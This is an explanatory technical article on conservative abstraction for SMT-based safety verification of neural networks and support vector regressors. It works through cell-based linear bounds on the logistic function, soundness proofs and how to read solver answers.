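# Conservative abstraction of neural networks and support vector regressors into linear constraints for SMT-based verification

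## What does it mean to verify a trained regression model?

Formal verification of a machine-learning model means proving mathematically that the trained model has a stated property on every input it could receive. One technique, conservative abstraction, replaces the curved functions inside the model, which automatic provers handle badly, with linear bounds that enclose them. The simplified model allows every output the trained model can produce, so a proof that the simplified model has the property also applies to the original.

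The technique was developed around regression models, which are functions learned from examples that take a list of numbers and return a number. One such model takes the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm and returns the position of its hand along one axis. Engineers usually train a model because nobody has a convenient formula for the true relationship, and this limits what can be proved about the model. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls it unrealistic to prove functional correctness for deep learning, that is, to show that a network implements the function it should. There is no mathematical definition of "recognise a cat", for example, to compare the network with. It is more realistic to prove a narrower property, such as never entering a bad state. For a regression model, the natural bad state is an output outside its permitted range.

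### Two kinds of model

A multi-layer perceptron is a neural network whose units, the neurons, sit in layers, with every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer. The simplest useful version has one hidden layer between input and output. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ, hidden neuron j computes a weighted sum and adds a constant, its bias:

zⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + βⱼ

This number is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function to it, here the logistic function

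σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 towards 1 and passes through 1/2 at z = 0. The output neuron takes a second weighted sum, over the m hidden neurons:

f(x) = c₁σ(z₁) + … + cₘσ(zₘ) + d

A network for the robot arm with three hidden neurons consists of 25 numbers: 18 input weights, three hidden biases, three output weights and one output bias.

A support vector regressor works by comparing the input with stored examples. Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, write it as a weighted sum of similarities plus a constant, which in simplified notation is

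f(x) = α₁K(s₁, x) + … + αₘK(sₘ, x) + d

The points s₁, …, sₘ are the support vectors, the training points that the model keeps. The function K is the kernel, which measures how similar the input is to a stored point, and the coefficients α may be positive or negative. Training gives a coefficient of zero to every example that the model fits to within a chosen tolerance, so those examples drop out of the sum. A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian,

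K(s, x) = e^(−γ‖s − x‖²),

where ‖s − x‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of s and x, and γ is a positive constant. The kernel equals 1 when the input coincides with the stored point and fades towards 0 as the two move apart.

Verification does not depend on how training produced the numbers in these formulas. In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent aimed at flight software, Zakrzewski attributed the bad reputation of neural networks to confusion about this point. Training can be unpredictable, but a trained network without feedback loops is a deterministic function and should in principle be no harder to certify than a look-up table.

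### The safety property

Let I be a box of inputs, meaning that each xᵢ lies between a fixed lower limit and a fixed upper limit. The model is safe if

for every x in I, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b

where a and b are limits that the engineer chooses. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave examples of outputs for which such limits matter: the reach of a manipulator, the percentage of a component in a mixture, the dose of a drug.

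The box is the precondition, the constraint we assume the input meets, and the interval is the postcondition, the constraint we must prove the output meets. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, uses the same two parts to state a wider family of properties, each requiring that whenever x meets the precondition and y = f(x), y meets the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition.

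Safety in this sense is a weak requirement. If the arm's permitted range runs from −0.35 to 0.35 metres, a model that returns 0 for every input is safe but useless, so accuracy needs a separate check.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

Regression models are usually judged by their error on examples they did not see in training. Pulina and Tacchella did this for the robot arm, using 141 examples from a simulator, all with hand positions inside ±0.35 metres. They left out one example at a time, retrained the model, and compared its prediction for that example with the known value. The root mean squared error was 0.024 metres and the largest single error was 0.123 metres, which they considered very satisfactory by the standards of the field. But using their verifier, they found a set of joint angles for which the simulator gave 0.17 metres and the network gave 0.484, an error of more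 than 0.3 metres.

Testing cannot rule out such a point, because the box contains infinitely many inputs and each test covers only one. Trying ten values for each of six joint angles takes a million tests, and trying a hundred takes a trillion and still leaves the inputs between the grid points untested. Random sampling needs fewer tests, but as Pulina and Tacchella note, it gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) likewise criticizes test sets in general, because accuracy on a test set is a statistical index that gives no certainty about any point outside the set.

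A finite set of tests can amount to a proof only if we also know something about how the model behaves between the tested points. Zakrzewski, who worked at an aerospace company, wanted to replace large look-up tables in aircraft with neural networks and needed a limit on the error everywhere. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) describes a method that evaluates the network on a uniform grid and then uses a Lipschitz constant K, a maximal growth rate, which means that the output can change by at most K·t over a distance t.

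If f has one input and u and v are neighbouring grid points a distance h apart, then at distance t from u towards v, f is at most f(u) + K·t and at most f(v) + K·(h − t). These two bounds meet at (f(u) + f(v) + K·h)/2, so f cannot exceed that value anywhere between u and v. For example, if f(u) = 0.30, f(v) = 0.32, h = 0.1 and K = 2, the upper bound is 0.41, which is too high to prove that f stays below a limit of 0.35. If h is 0.02 instead, the bound drops to 0.33, which proves that f stays below the limit between u and v.

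The procedure gives a real guarantee, though Zakrzewski conceded that it was "not particularly elegant". Its weakness is the grid, because the number of points multiplies with every additional input. A single K for the whole network also has to allow for the steepest place, which makes it pessimistic wherever the network is flatter.

### What an SMT solver does

Another approach is to use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that can reason about all real numbers at once. It decides whether a set of constraints, which may be combined with "and", "or" and "not", has a solution. The theory determines what form each constraint can take. In linear real arithmetic, a constraint compares a sum of real variables, each multiplied by a fixed weight, with a constant. For example, 3x − 2y ≤ 7 is allowed, but x·y ≤ 7 and e^x ≤ 7 are not.

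Leofante and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three constraints that must all hold:

- x ≥ y
- y > 0 or x > 0
- y ≤ 0

The solver first sets the arithmetic aside. It writes A for x ≥ y, B for y > 0 and C for x > 0. Since y ≤ 0 is just the denial of y > 0, the Boolean skeleton of the problem is

A and (B or C) and not B.

A search over truth values finds that A must be true, B false and C true. A second component, the theory solver, then checks whether any real numbers satisfy all the corresponding inequalities: x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0. The pair x = 1, y = 0 does, so the solver returns "satisfiable" with that pair as evidence.

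If the first constraint is reversed to x ≤ y, the skeleton and its only solution stay the same, but the theory solver must now check 0 < x ≤ y ≤ 0, which is impossible. It reports that A true, B false and C true cannot hold together. The SMT solver adds this constraint to the skeleton, searches again, finds no remaining combination of true and false, and returns "unsatisfiable". Two rounds of a finite search have then ruled out all of the infinitely many pairs of real numbers, which testing could not do.

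### Proof by refutation

Safety is a claim about all inputs, but a solver looks for one solution, so the engineer has it look for a violation. The engineer asserts the model, the precondition and the negation of the postcondition together. Any solution the solver finds describes an unsafe input. If the constraints are unsatisfiable, no unsafe input exists, and the property holds.

Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron, f(x) = 3σ(4x − 2) − 1, and the claim that its output lies in [−1, 2] for every x between 0 and 1. The constraints are:

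- z = 4x − 2
- s = σ(z)
- y = 3s − 1
- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- y < −1 or y > 2

The last line is the negated postcondition. It contains an "or" because an output can fall below or above the allowed interval. This is one reason to use a solver that handles Boolean structure as well as inequalities.

Four of the five lines are already linear. Likewise, once training has fixed the weights of a perceptron of any size, every weighted sum is a linear constraint, and only the activation functions fall outside the theory. Many newer networks replace the logistic, which has no straight piece, with the rectified linear unit, max(0, z). This function consists of two straight pieces, so an "or" between two linear cases captures it exactly. In a support vector regressor, the outer sum is linear in the kernel values, but a Gaussian kernel is not linear in the inputs, because it squares a distance, which multiplies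 variables by themselves, and then applies an exponential. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019), which deals with classifiers, splits the Gaussian kernel into the same two parts and requires a safe approximation of each.

The concrete model is the trained model as a mathematical function over the real numbers. Abstraction replaces it in the solver with an abstract model, a set of linear constraints that allows every input-output pair of the concrete model and usually others.

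For the small network, a very crude abstract model is enough. It replaces s = σ(z) with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, which is true of every value of the logistic function. Since y < −1 would require s < 0 and y > 2 would require s > 1, the constraints are unsatisfiable, so the claim holds for the abstract model and therefore for the concrete network.

Crude bounds are not always enough to prove a true claim. Suppose the claim is that the output lies in [−0.8, 1.8]. The solver can pick s = 0, which gives y = −1, and it reports a violation. But on this box the concrete network's logistic stays between about 0.12 and 0.88, and its output between about −0.64 and 1.64, so the claim holds. The violation is a spurious counterexample, which bounds that follow the curve more closely would remove. A "satisfiable" answer may therefore only mean that the abstraction was too coarse, although "unsatisfiable" still proves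 the claim for the trained model.

### Where the method came from

Pulina and Tacchella introduced this combination of abstraction and constraint solving for multi-layer perceptrons in 2010. Their tool, NeVer, built the abstract network and passed it to an existing solver, HySAT. They borrowed the underlying idea from abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot published in 1977 for analysing programs. An analyser based on this theory computes with sets of values, such as intervals, instead of single values.

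They believed that nobody had investigated formal verification of this kind of learned function before. A survey by Leofante and colleagues makes a narrower claim, crediting Zakrzewski with the first analytical approach to verifying a network's accuracy and the 2010 paper with the first automated verification of shallow networks, those with few layers. Pulina and Tacchella are among the survey's four authors, so it is not an independent assessment. *Verifying Properties of Neural Networks* (2001) had also explored formal methods for recurrent networks, whose connections form loops. The narrower claim still seems right, because Zakrzewski's method bounds a function between grid points and does not use a solver to search a logical description of the network for a violation.

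Verification of support vector regressors followed some years later. Leofante and Tacchella (2016), in *Learning in physical domains*, used SMT solving to prove that a regressor's predictions stay within bounds as long as its inputs meet stated preconditions. They considered an agent that learns by acting in the physical world, where new examples are hard to obtain and a prediction far out of range can do damage. Leofante, Pulina and Tacchella (2016), in *Learning with safety requirements*, applied the same method to perceptrons and support vector machines, combining an SMT solver with a suitable abstraction.

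## How is a multi-layer perceptron rewritten as linear constraints?

The crude bound 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 was enough to prove one claim about a network with a single hidden neuron. A tighter abstract model keeps the network's linear parts unchanged and encloses each logistic function piece by piece.

### Variables and exact equations

A network with n inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and one output needs n + 2m + 1 real variables in the solver. These are xᵢ for each input, zⱼ for each hidden neuron's pre-activation, hⱼ for that neuron's output, and y for the network's output. The robot-arm network has six inputs and three hidden neurons, so it needs 13 variables.

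The weighted sums become equations:

- zⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + βⱼ, for each hidden neuron j
- y = c₁h₁ + … + cₘhₘ + d

Both kinds of equation are linear and exact. The precondition adds two inequalities per input, Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ, where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the limits of the input box.

Other encodings differ mainly in which variables they define. Albarghouthi gives every node its own copy of each incoming value, then adds equations that set each copy equal to the output it comes from. Each node's formula can then be written independently of the rest of the network, and the whole encoding grows in proportion to the number of nodes and connections. *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for verifying networks again after compression, also has variables for the input and output of every neuron.

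So far nothing connects zⱼ to hⱼ, so the solver could set hⱼ to a million and the equations would still hold. The network also requires hⱼ = σ(zⱼ), which the rest of the construction replaces with linear constraints.

### The range of each pre-activation

The logistic function is defined over the whole real line, but a given neuron uses only part of it, which can be found with interval arithmetic. The neuron's pre-activation is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. It is smallest when these limits are swapped.

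For example, let z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 2. The largest value of z is 3·1 − 2·(−1) + 1 = 6 and the smallest is 3·0 − 2·2 + 1 = −3.

This range is exact in the first hidden layer, because each input occurs once in the sum and the inputs vary independently, so some corner of the box reaches each end. In a deeper network, the output ranges of one layer can serve as the input limits of the next. If a pre-activation lies in [−3, 6], for example, the neuron's output lies in [σ(−3), σ(6)]. But the outputs of one layer don't vary independently, because they all depend on the same inputs, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for this. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* gives a small example in which the computed upper limit of an output neuron is 5. Reaching it would require one hidden neuron to equal 5 while another equals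 6, and no permitted input produces both. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, the overestimate tends to grow with the number of layers.

A range that is too wide is still safe to use because it contains every value that can occur. If we divide it into segments of a fixed width, a wider range needs more segments, some of which no input ever reaches. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each neuron's range evenly into segments. If the number of segments stays the same, a wider range makes each segment longer and the bounds on it weaker.

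### Cells

Cut the range of a pre-activation into intervals of length p, the cells, with a shorter one at the end if p doesn't divide the range evenly. Take one cell, from u to v. The logistic function is increasing, so its value on the cell is smallest at u and largest at v. This gives the constraint

if u ≤ z ≤ v then σ(u) ≤ h ≤ σ(v).

The numbers σ(u) and σ(v) are constants that a program works out before the solver starts. The solver therefore sees only comparisons between variables and constants, joined by Boolean connectives. An implication "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the constraint for one cell becomes two clauses:

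- z < u or z > v or h ≥ σ(u)
- z < u or z > v or h ≤ σ(v)

On a graph of h against z, each cell is a rectangle, and the curve runs through it from the bottom left corner to the top right. The slope of the logistic function, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is never more than 1/4, so a rectangle of width p is at most p/4 high. Narrower cells give shorter rectangles and a closer fit but require more constraints. Sloping the top and bottom edges can improve the fit further.

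The construction relies on little about the logistic function except that it is always increasing. For a decreasing function, the two bounds swap. The hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped activation function, has a maximum slope of 1, so its rectangles can be up to p high. Some activation functions, such as the GELU, both rise and fall. Li and colleagues write such a function as the difference of two increasing functions and enclose each separately, which doubles the number of activation variables in that layer.

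### A network whose output is always 1

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

y = σ(2x) + σ(−2x), with x between −1 and 1.

The logistic function satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the two terms always add up to 1. This makes the network a convenient example, because any other output in the abstract model is an error that the abstraction introduced.

Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds here. Each pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2], so each neuron's output ranges over [σ(−2), σ(2)], which is about [0.119, 0.881]. Adding the two ranges gives [0.238, 1.762]. The upper end combines the first neuron's output at x = 1 with the second neuron's output at x = −1, although x cannot take both values at once.

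Now cut [−2, 2] into four cells of width 1. The abstract model consists of

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- z₁ = 2x
- z₂ = −2x
- y = h₁ + h₂

and, for each of the two neurons j,

- if −2 ≤ zⱼ ≤ −1 then σ(−2) ≤ hⱼ ≤ σ(−1)
- if −1 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 0 then σ(−1) ≤ hⱼ ≤ σ(0)
- if 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1 then σ(0) ≤ hⱼ ≤ σ(1)
- if 1 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 2 then σ(1) ≤ hⱼ ≤ σ(2)

The five constants are about 0.119, 0.269, 0.5, 0.731 and 0.881. For the first neuron and the cell from 0 to 1, the clauses that reach the solver are

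- z₁ < 0 or z₁ > 1 or h₁ ≥ 0.5
- z₁ < 0 or z₁ > 1 or h₁ ≤ σ(1)

Each neuron has four cells, which makes 16 pairs of cells. But z₂ is always −z₁, so only four of these pairs share more than a single value of x:

| x | Cell of z₁ | Cell of z₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | [−2, −1] | [1, 2] | 0.119 to 0.269 | 0.731 to 0.881 | 0.850 to 1.150 |
| −0.5 to 0 | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | 0.269 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.731 | 0.769 to 1.231 |
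| 0 to 0.5 | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | 0.5 to 0.731 | 0.269 to 0.5 | 0.769 to 1.231 |
| 0.5 to 1 | [1, 2] | [−2, −1] | 0.731 to 0.881 | 0.119 to 0.269 | 0.850 to 1.150 |

The output of the abstract model therefore lies in [0.769, 1.231]. The solver doesn't print this range, but we can use it to test the upper end. It returns "satisfiable" if we add y > 1.23 to the model and "unsatisfiable" if we add y > 1.232 instead.

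With cells of width 0.5, the worst case is again next to x = 0. There one neuron's output lies between 0.5 and σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622, and the other's between σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.378 and 0.5, so the range shrinks to [0.878, 1.122]. In general, if the cells have width p and 0 is one of their endpoints, the output of this abstract model can be wrong by up to σ(p) − 1/2 in either direction, which falls roughly in proportion to p.

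Suppose the claim is that the output y stays between 0.8 and 1.2. With cells of width 1, the solver can report a violation such as x = 0.25, h₁ = 0.73, h₂ = 0.49 and y = 1.22. This violation is spurious because the real network has h₁ ≈ 0.622 and h₂ ≈ 0.378 at that input. Narrowing the cells to width 0.5 makes the constraints unsatisfiable, so the claim holds.

The improvement depends on both the cells and the equations z₁ = 2x and z₂ = −2x, which tie the two neurons to the same x. Without the equations, the solver could set both pre-activations to 2, even with all the cells and the ranges −2 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 2 in place. The output range would then return to [0.238, 1.762], however narrow the cells were. A cell turns information about x into information about a neuron's output, so when two neurons depend on the same x, the solver can use limits on one to limit the other. Interval arithmetic loses this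 connection when it replaces h₁ and h₂ with two separate ranges.

If the two neurons take different inputs, as in σ(2x₁) + σ(−2x₂), there is no dependency between them to exploit. The network's true output range is [0.238, 1.762], so no sound method could give a narrower one.

### Why every cell should apply at once

Neighbouring cells share an endpoint. When a pre-activation lands exactly on it, the way we combine the cells changes the answer.

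The model above joins its implications with "and", so all of them must hold. At x = 0.5, z₁ = 1 lies in both [0, 1] and [1, 2], so both implications apply. One requires h₁ ≤ σ(1) and the other requires h₁ ≥ σ(1), so h₁ = σ(1). Similarly, z₂ = −1 forces h₂ = σ(−1). The output is therefore exactly 1, as in the real network. The abstract model has no error at this point because neighbouring rectangles meet only at a corner, and the curve passes through that corner.

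A different encoding requires each neuron to choose one cell and obey the bounds of that cell:

(0 ≤ z ≤ 1 and σ(0) ≤ h ≤ σ(1)) or (1 ≤ z ≤ 2 and σ(1) ≤ h ≤ σ(2)) or …

This is weaker because it allows the two neurons to use cells from different input ranges. At x = 0.5, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. The constraints allow the first neuron to use the cell [1, 2], which belongs to inputs above 0.5 and where h₁ can be as high as σ(2), about 0.881. They also allow the second neuron to use [−1, 0], which belongs to inputs below 0.5 and where h₂ can be as high as 0.5. The output can then be as high as 1.381. The opposite mismatch allows an output as low as 0.619.

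The worst point is x = 0, where both pre-activations are 0. With cells of width 1, the output can reach 1.462 if both neurons use [0, 1] and fall to 0.538 if both use [−1, 0]. With cells of width 0.5, the range is [0.755, 1.245]. For both widths, the possible error is twice what it was with the implications.

This only happens at a handful of isolated inputs, but a single one is enough to block a proof.

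The weaker form is still natural to write down. Standard encodings for mixed-integer programming, which allows linear constraints over both real and whole-number variables, give each neuron a 0-or-1 variable for every cell and require these variables to add up to 1. Li and colleagues use a more compact binary code for the same choice because their method is designed for Ising machines, hardware that searches over two-valued variables. In their definition, a neuron selects exactly one cell, and at an endpoint shared by two cells it may select either. Using narrower cells reduces the extra error and can make up for it.

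Half-open cells avoid the double choice, but they can make the output range lopsided. Albarghouthi uses cells such as −1 < z ≤ 0 and 0 < z ≤ 1, so that every pre-activation belongs to only one. In the example with width 1, the upper end of the range is then 1.231, as with closed cells. But at x = 0 both pre-activations fall into the cell that ends at 0, where each output may be anything above σ(−1), so the sum can come arbitrarily close to 0.538. Switching to closed cells only requires changing < to ≤.

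Because σ(1) is irrational, a program has to round it up where it is an upper bound, for example to 0.7311, and down where it is a lower bound, for example to 0.7310. Albarghouthi's illustration uses 0.73 for both bounds, which excludes the true value of the logistic function at z = 1.

### Pre-activations outside the cells

If the cells cover the whole range computed by interval arithmetic, no permitted input can produce a pre-activation outside them. If the cells leave a gap, the two encodings fail in opposite ways.

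Suppose someone divides only [−1, 1] into cells in the example. For x = 0.8 the pre-activations are 1.6 and −1.6, and neither is in any cell. If the encoding uses implications, every "if" part is false, so h₁ and h₂ are unconstrained. The solver will report absurd violations, and the engineer will notice the problem. If the encoding instead requires a choice of one cell per neuron, there is no cell to choose, so the constraints have no solution at x = 0.8. This excludes every input with |x| > 0.5 from the check, and an "unsatisfiable" answer does not cover those inputs. The second failure is far more dangerous because the result looks like a proof. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the cells cover all pre-activation values that their interval calculation allows.

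Another way to close the gap is to add two unbounded tail cells, using the fact that the logistic function stays between 0 and 1:

- if z ≤ −1 then 0 ≤ h ≤ σ(−1)
- if z ≥ 1 then σ(1) ≤ h ≤ 1

With these two tails and the cells [−1, 0] and [0, 1], the output range in the example is [0.731, 1.269]. This is slightly wider than the [0.769, 1.231] from four cells of width 1, because the bounds in a tail cell don't use the fact that z never goes beyond 2. But with the tails, the cells cover every real number, so the encoding doesn't depend on a correct calculation of the ranges. The tails also reduce the number of cells needed when weights are large. Without them, a neuron whose pre-activation ranges from −200 to 200 would need 400 cells of width 1, nearly all of them where the curve is almost flat.

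### The original definition

Pulina and Tacchella also used tails, but their bounds differ from σ(u) ≤ h ≤ σ(v). The logistic function has a maximum slope of 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any interval of length p. They based their bounds on this fact and used the same value, p/4, for every cell.

Let t₀ be the point where the logistic function equals p/4, and t₁ the point where it equals 1 − p/4. For p = 0.5 these are about −1.95 and 1.95. Let g be the largest multiple of p that is not above z, which is the left end of the cell that contains z. For a single pre-activation z, their bounds are:

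- if z ≤ t₀ then 0 ≤ h ≤ p/4
- if t₀ < z < t₁ then σ(g) ≤ h ≤ σ(g) + p/4
- if z ≥ t₁ then 1 − p/4 ≤ h ≤ 1

In the middle case, the lower bound is the same as before, but the upper bound is the value at the left end plus p/4 instead of the value at the right end. Near z = 0, where the curve is steepest, this makes almost no difference. With p = 0.5, the cell that starts at 0 gets an upper bound of 0.625 instead of 0.622. The bound is looser further from 0. The cell that starts at 1.5 gets 0.943 instead of 0.881, so its rectangle is about twice as high as it needs to be.

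Rounding z down to a multiple of p also makes the cells half-open, this time with the left end included. In the example, x = 0 puts both neurons in the cell that starts at 0, and each output can rise to 0.5 + p/4. If we apply the bounds to one value of x at a time, the output range is [0.75, 1.5] for p = 1 and [0.875, 1.25] for p = 0.5. With closed cells and exact endpoint values, the corresponding ranges were [0.769, 1.231] and [0.878, 1.122].

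A bigger difference is that Pulina and Tacchella defined the abstract network on intervals instead of single numbers. The network takes a box as input and outputs an interval. Its abstract activation function computes the lower bound from the left end of an interval of pre-activations and the upper bound from the right end. Their safety condition requires the output interval to stay within the limits for every box contained in the input domain.

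Taken literally, this condition is very strict, because the input domain is one of those boxes. In the example, we would have to evaluate the abstract network on the whole interval [−1, 1], where both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. With p = 1 or p = 0.5, [−2, 2] reaches into both tails. The published definition does not cover that case, and the only safe way to complete it is 0 ≤ h ≤ 1, which gives an output range of [0, 2]. A smaller p narrows the range towards [0.238, 1.762] but no further. Plain interval arithmetic gives that same limit, so the shared x does not tighten the range.

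The difficulty disappears if x is an ordinary variable of linear real arithmetic, to which the solver assigns one real number at a time. Pulina and Tacchella wrote that they gave HySAT a Boolean combination of linear arithmetic constraints that modelled the abstract network, but they did not list the constraints, so it isn't clear which of the two readings their tool used.

Later papers describe the method in ways that are hard to reconcile without the definition. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* presents it as a mapping between intervals, with a drawing of the rectangles. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for networks of rectified linear units, describes the method as replacing activation functions with piecewise linear approximations. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) also describes the replacements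 as piecewise linear, but adds that they form lower and upper bounds.

The interval description is the most accurate. Both bounds are constant within a cell, so across the whole range they form two staircases, one below the curve and one above it. A constant is a linear function, so the wording of Huang and colleagues is also correct. "Piecewise linear approximation" on its own is misleading because it suggests a single chain of straight segments that follows the curve. A segment from z = 0 to z = 1 would give h ≈ 0.616 at z = 0.5, where the logistic function is about 0.622. A model that allowed only 0.616 would exclude the neuron's real output, so a proof about the model would not carry over to the network.

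## Why does a proof about the abstract model hold for the trained one?

A safety proof carries over to the trained network only if the abstract model includes everything the network can do. We can prove that the cell construction meets this condition. This guarantee is usually called soundness, though Pulina and Tacchella called it consistency.

### The theorem

Suppose the abstract model meets two conditions:

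- Every weighted sum in the network appears as an exact equation.
- For every nonlinear function σ in the network and every value z that can reach it, the pair (z, σ(z)) satisfies the constraints that replace the function.

Because the abstraction is conservative, if the abstract model, the precondition and the negated postcondition have no common solution, the trained model meets the postcondition on every input that meets the precondition.

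The weighted sums are already exact, so the proof only has to show that replacing the activations never excludes a real run of the network.

### The proof

Each neuron's pre-activation z lies in some cell from u to v, because the cells cover every value z can take. The logistic function is increasing, so σ(u) ≤ σ(z) ≤ σ(v), and the real output h = σ(z) satisfies the implication for that cell. It also satisfies the implications for all other cells, because z lies outside them and their "if" parts are false. If z is an endpoint that two cells share, both implications apply, and both hold because σ(z) is the top of one rectangle and the bottom of the other.

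Next, we run the concrete network on any input in the box and assign the input and every number the network computes to the solver's corresponding variables. The input satisfies the precondition. If the numbers satisfy every constraint up to some layer, they also satisfy the constraints of the next layer. Its pre-activations satisfy their equations because the network computed them with the same weighted sums, and its outputs satisfy the cell constraints by the argument for one neuron. By induction, the numbers satisfy the whole abstract model.

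If the encoding also includes the ranges from interval arithmetic, the induction must also prove that the values stay within them. When the outputs of one layer lie within their computed ranges, the weighted sums of the next layer lie within theirs. Albarghouthi proves this for a plain sum: if l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, then l + l′ ≤ x + y ≤ u + u′.

Suppose the concrete model had an unsafe input x. Then x and the values the model computes from it would satisfy the abstract model, the precondition and the negated postcondition, the last because y = f(x) would lie outside the allowed output limits. The solver's constraints would therefore have a solution. If they have none, the concrete model has no unsafe input, which proves the theorem.

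The same proof covers support vector regressors, such as those Leofante and Tacchella verified, once linear bounds enclose each kernel value. For both neural networks and support vector regressors, the proof applies to the model as a function over the real numbers, so rounding errors in a running program need a separate argument.

### Checking the proof by machine

Albarghouthi traces proofs of this kind to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials was correct. Turing proved a lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas. In a neural network, the operations of single neurons take the place of the instructions.

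In practice, the theorem's weak point is its second condition. If a programmer writes a wrong bound for one activation function, proofs that use it can't be trusted, and the mistake doesn't show in the solver's answer. Researchers have therefore started to check the bounding rules by machine. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a procedure that either proves a verifier's rules for bounding each kind of operation sound or finds a bug. Its proofs apply to networks with any number of layers. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove soundness for a whole network by induction over its nodes, in the order the network computes them. Its bounds apply to the same description of the network that the program executes, so there is no separate export step to trust.

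Both systems deal with verifiers that propagate bounds forward from layer to layer rather than with cells in an SMT solver, but the argument has the same structure.

### Two definitions of soundness

Albarghouthi defines an abstraction as sound if the computed set of outputs contains every output that the function can produce. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) call an abstract model sound if the property that the engineer wants to prove holds for the concrete model whenever it holds for the abstract one.

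The definition by Wu and colleagues describes what an engineer wants, but it is hard to use as a test. If the concrete model has the property, any set of constraints counts as sound for that property, even a contradictory one. Inclusion is stricter, and we can check it one neuron at a time without knowing whether the property holds. Inclusion also doesn't depend on the postcondition, so the engineer can use one abstract model to test many output limits.

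### Close is not good enough

The proof needs bounds that enclose the curve, and accuracy is no substitute. Between z = 0 and z = 1, the straight line that joins the endpoints of the logistic curve is

h = 0.5 + (σ(1) − 0.5)z ≈ 0.5 + 0.231z

The line stays within 0.0071 of the curve, while the rectangle for the same cell allows errors of up to 0.231, more than thirty times as much.

Suppose an engineer replaces the logistic function with this line in the solver and claims that h ≤ 0.62 for every z between 0 and 0.5. The line is highest at z = 0.5, where it reaches about 0.616, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the claim looks proved. But the claim is false, because σ(0.5) ≈ 0.6225. With the rectangle, h = 0.7 is allowed, so the solver would return "satisfiable", which is not very informative but doesn't certify a false claim.

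The line is easy to repair. The logistic curve bends downwards for positive z, so the line lies on or below it throughout the cell and is a valid lower bound. Raising the line by 0.0071 gives a valid upper bound. The strip between the two lines encloses the curve and is far narrower than the rectangle. At z = 0.5 the strip's top edge is at about 0.6226, so the solver can no longer prove the false claim h ≤ 0.62, but it can prove the true claim h ≤ 0.623.

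A model can also err in the other direction by allowing too few runs. For example, any violation in a table of tested inputs and their outputs is real, but finding none proves nothing about untested inputs. The conclusions we can draw from the solver's answer depend on how the runs its constraints allow relate to the concrete model's runs.

| The constraints allow | "Unsatisfiable" | "Satisfiable" |
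|---|---|---|
| exactly the concrete runs | safe | unsafe |
| all concrete runs and some others | safe | undecided |
| only some of the concrete runs | undecided | unsafe |
| some concrete runs and some others, but not all concrete runs | undecided | undecided |

A conservative abstraction belongs in the second row. The straight line without the upper line paired with it belongs in the last row, where neither answer is reliable by itself.

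### What a "satisfiable" answer means

*Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2019) explains that a counterexample for a model that controls a prosthetic hand from muscle signals is either an artifact of the abstraction or a true violation. The solver's solution includes input values, so an engineer can tell which it is by running the concrete model on them. If the concrete model's output breaks the postcondition, the model is unsafe. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, but other inputs may still cause a real violation. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

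The answers can be read this way however the abstract model is built. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) deals with a quite different abstraction, which merges neurons to make the network smaller. There too, an "unsatisfiable" result also holds for the original network, while a counterexample may be spurious.

The method is therefore sound, but it is incomplete because it can fail to prove a true claim for a given cell width. The incompleteness comes from the abstraction, since SMT solvers can decide any set of constraints in linear real arithmetic if they have enough time. Albarghouthi notes that the literature calls constraint-based verification "complete" and abstraction-based verification "approximate". Conservative abstraction with an SMT solver doesn't fit neatly under either label because it runs a complete search on an approximate description of the concrete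 model.

The weighted sums cause no loss, because the solver works with them exactly, so the incompleteness comes entirely from the nonlinear functions.

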